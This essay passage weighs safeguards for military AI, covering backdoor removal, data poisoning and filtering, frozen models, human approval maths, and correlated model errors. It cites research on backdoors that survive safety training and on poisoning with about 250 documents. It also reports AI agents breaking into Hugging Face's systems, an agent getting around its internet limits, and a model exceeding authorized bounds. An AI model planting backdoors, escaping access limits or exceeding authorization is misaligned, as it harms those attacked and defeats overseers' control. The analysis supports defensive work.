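Removing a backdoor can reduce performance even less. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested a method that first removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on normal inputs, where a backdoor may hide, and then briefly retrains the rest on clean data. In the best case, the backdoor stopped working altogether and accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.4 points.

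Pruning a model is a kind of purge, but it removes parts the model hardly uses, and developers can measure the lost accuracy the same day.

But an army that doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't easily check that the backdoor is gone. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors they planted in language models could survive standard safety training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. A small loss of accuracy may therefore provide much less security than the best results suggest.

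### Frozen models and closed data

Regimes that fear coups restrict what their officers learn. The equivalent for AI is to stop a model from changing after its developers have tested it, or to control the data it learns from.

Freezing a model prevents an enemy from corrupting it through new training data. It also keeps test results valid for longer, since the model in service is the one the testers examined. The Claude models that the Pentagon used were already frozen in this sense. As the California court explained in its order, a deployed model can't change on its own, and an improved version has to be trained as a new model and go through new security tests.

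The drawback is that the enemy changes. He may repaint his vehicles, jam new radio frequencies or use drones that didn't exist when the developers collected their data. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured a civilian version of this problem in *Wild-Time*. They trained models on older data, such as news articles and medical records, and tested them on newer data, where the models performed 20 percent worse on average than on data from the training period. They tried thirteen training methods, several designed to cope with change, and none solved the problem.

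An enemy trying to escape detection should make a model outdated faster than changing fashions in news articles do. A frozen military model might therefore lose more than 20 percent, but nobody has published a comparable wartime figure.

Frequent replacement solves this but allows less testing. Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. If certification took 15 months, the middle of Saunders's range, the model would be 15 months old when it entered service. Saunders was describing the replacement of a whole system, and updating an approved one should take less time, but 30 days still leaves little time to look for a hidden loyalty.

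Freezing a deployed model does less lasting damage than restricting training does to an army, because developers can train and test a new version elsewhere while the old one stays in service, then replace every copy at once.

Controlling the training data guards against an earlier attack, in which someone adds malicious documents to that data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 such documents could plant a simple backdoor in a language model. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on far more text. An army therefore can't assume that a huge training set will make a few hundred malicious documents harmless.

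A fully closed data set would give better protection but leave out most of the data that makes general-purpose models useful, so filtering is a compromise. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering increased the computing needed for training by less than 1 percent, and they found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The model also resisted later attempts to teach it the missing material far better than models with other safeguards did.

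That result compares well with limits on military exercises, but it may not carry over to military AI. A civilian assistant doesn't need to know how to make a pathogen, but a military planning system must know how to surround a headquarters or cut its communications. A coup plotter would want the same knowledge, so filtering it out would also make the system less effective in war.

### Human approval

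Requiring a person to approve a system's actions resembles dual command, in which a commissar checked a commander's decisions. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, as revised in 2023, says that autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It also exempts some weapons from a special review by senior officials. These include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle.

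Suppose 20 missiles arrive within 60 seconds and an operator needs 5 seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve only 12 shots, so 8 missiles get through. An unsupervised system stops all 20 if it is sound. If it is compromised, it stops none and does as much additional harm as *L* missiles getting through, for example by firing at friendly aircraft.

Let *p* be the probability that the system is compromised. Without approval, the expected loss is *p*(20 + *L*) missiles. With approval it is 8, assuming that approval removes the whole risk from a compromised system. Approval is therefore better when

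*p* > 8/(20 + *L*)

*p* has to exceed 40 percent if a compromised system does no additional harm, but 10 percent is enough if the additional harm is equivalent to 60 missiles.

The assumption that approval removes the risk is optimistic, because an operator can refuse a shot at a friendly aircraft but can't approve a shot that the system never proposes. If approval prevents the additional harm but a compromised system still stops no missiles, the expected loss with approval is 8(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, and approval is better only when *p* exceeds 8/(8 + *L*).

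Commanders can also reduce the loss in performance by having the operator approve the defence against the whole attack at once. Two missiles, for example, might still get through while the operator decides.

| Form of approval | Threshold for *p* if *L* = 0 | Threshold for *p* if *L* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Every shot; removes the whole risk | 40% | 10% |
| Every shot; prevents only the additional harm | Never worthwhile | 12% |
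| Once for the whole attack; removes the whole risk | 10% | 2.5% |

The last row is the most optimistic, because an operator who decides only once, at the start, has less chance to notice a bad shot later. Adding a second operator would also save time. Two people could approve 24 shots in a minute, enough for all 20 missiles, so this would require another trained operator but would avoid the lost interceptions.

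Human approval also fails when people trust the machine too much. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men aboard. The system had mistakenly classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew accepted this and fired. A compromised system could deliberately misclassify a target to the same effect.

Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that, in the war in Ukraine, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An army would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten.

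The pilot typically still chooses the target, and the software takes over for the final approach, when jamming or the terrain may cut the radio link. The figures therefore measure the performance lost by steering a drone by radio all the way to its target, rather than by requiring a human to approve the attack. An army could keep human approval and still get most of the software's benefit, though the pilot might be unable to call off the attack once the link was lost.

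The figures are also estimates, not results from a controlled trial. Autonomous drones may have better cameras and more experienced crews, and the drones' makers benefit from high figures. Even so, these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Delay matters much less in slower work. An analyst who spends five minutes checking a list of targets for tomorrow's strike may not make the army any less effective.

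### Several independent systems

Buying several AI systems is the counterpart of counterbalancing, and it helps only if the systems don't fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether ordinary programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

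Each version then ran on the same million test cases. Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1 percent of cases. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as expected if the failures were independent. The programmers made mistakes in the same places, without copying one another, because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

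The redundancy still has value. Suppose three systems vote on each launch and each is wrong 1 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in about 0.03 percent of cases. If joint errors were ten times as common, it would be wrong in about 0.3 percent, still well below the 1 percent for a single system.

The voting rule matters as much as the number of systems. If all three must agree before a launch, independent errors will block about 3 percent of sound launches, and an enemy who corrupts one system can block every launch. Under majority voting, one corrupted system can neither force nor prevent a launch as long as the other two work properly. The army still has to buy, run and maintain three systems, and wait for two of them to agree.

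AI models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four choices would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them.

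The best language models tend to make the same errors, so an army that wants independent checks may have to include a weaker model. It could also use a check that isn't a language model, such as a radar with conventional software.

Models from different companies can make the same errors without being disloyal in the same way. Two models might both misread a photograph, for example, when only one has a planted backdoor. But an enemy can look for weaknesses that several models share, and will choose when to exploit them. Neither study tested that kind of attack.

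The Pentagon now uses models from several companies, mostly for reasons of competition and supply. Michael said that different models suit different missions. If each mission relies on one model, having several suppliers protects the Pentagon against the loss of one, but no second model checks any particular decision.

### Speed against caution

Hegseth's January strategy treats safeguards mainly as a source of delay. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what its developers and operators intend. He told officials to remove obstacles in areas including testing, certification and security approvals, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials must report monthly on how quickly they deploy AI. The strategy includes no comparable measure of alignment,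 though it calls for tests of whether models are objective.

The US Navy has made the same trade-off in its AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Pentagon's generative AI platform grew from 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

Hegseth's reasoning can be sound for some systems. In the missile example, an unsupervised defence is better if the chance of compromise, *p*, is 1 percent, even when *L* is 60. The reasoning is much harder to defend as a rule for every system, because *p* and *L* vary so much. Flaws in a program that writes office memos do little harm, but a flawed missile defence program could shoot down friendly aircraft. An army that tests less will also know less about *p*.

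OpenAI made the opposite choice several times in 2026. During a test of hacking skills in July, some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

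In September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI responded with a wider pause covering its most capable models whenever they used outside tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month the company shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

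These decisions gave up capability for control, as a ruler does when he keeps his best brigade in barracks. OpenAI hasn't published how much capability it lost. The decisions are also weak evidence of what an army would do, because OpenAI risked losing customers and its lead over competitors, whereas an army at war may lose soldiers while it waits. OpenAI also had unusually direct evidence that its agents were dangerous, because they had attacked another company. The Pentagon had no comparable public evidence about the models it was hurrying into service.
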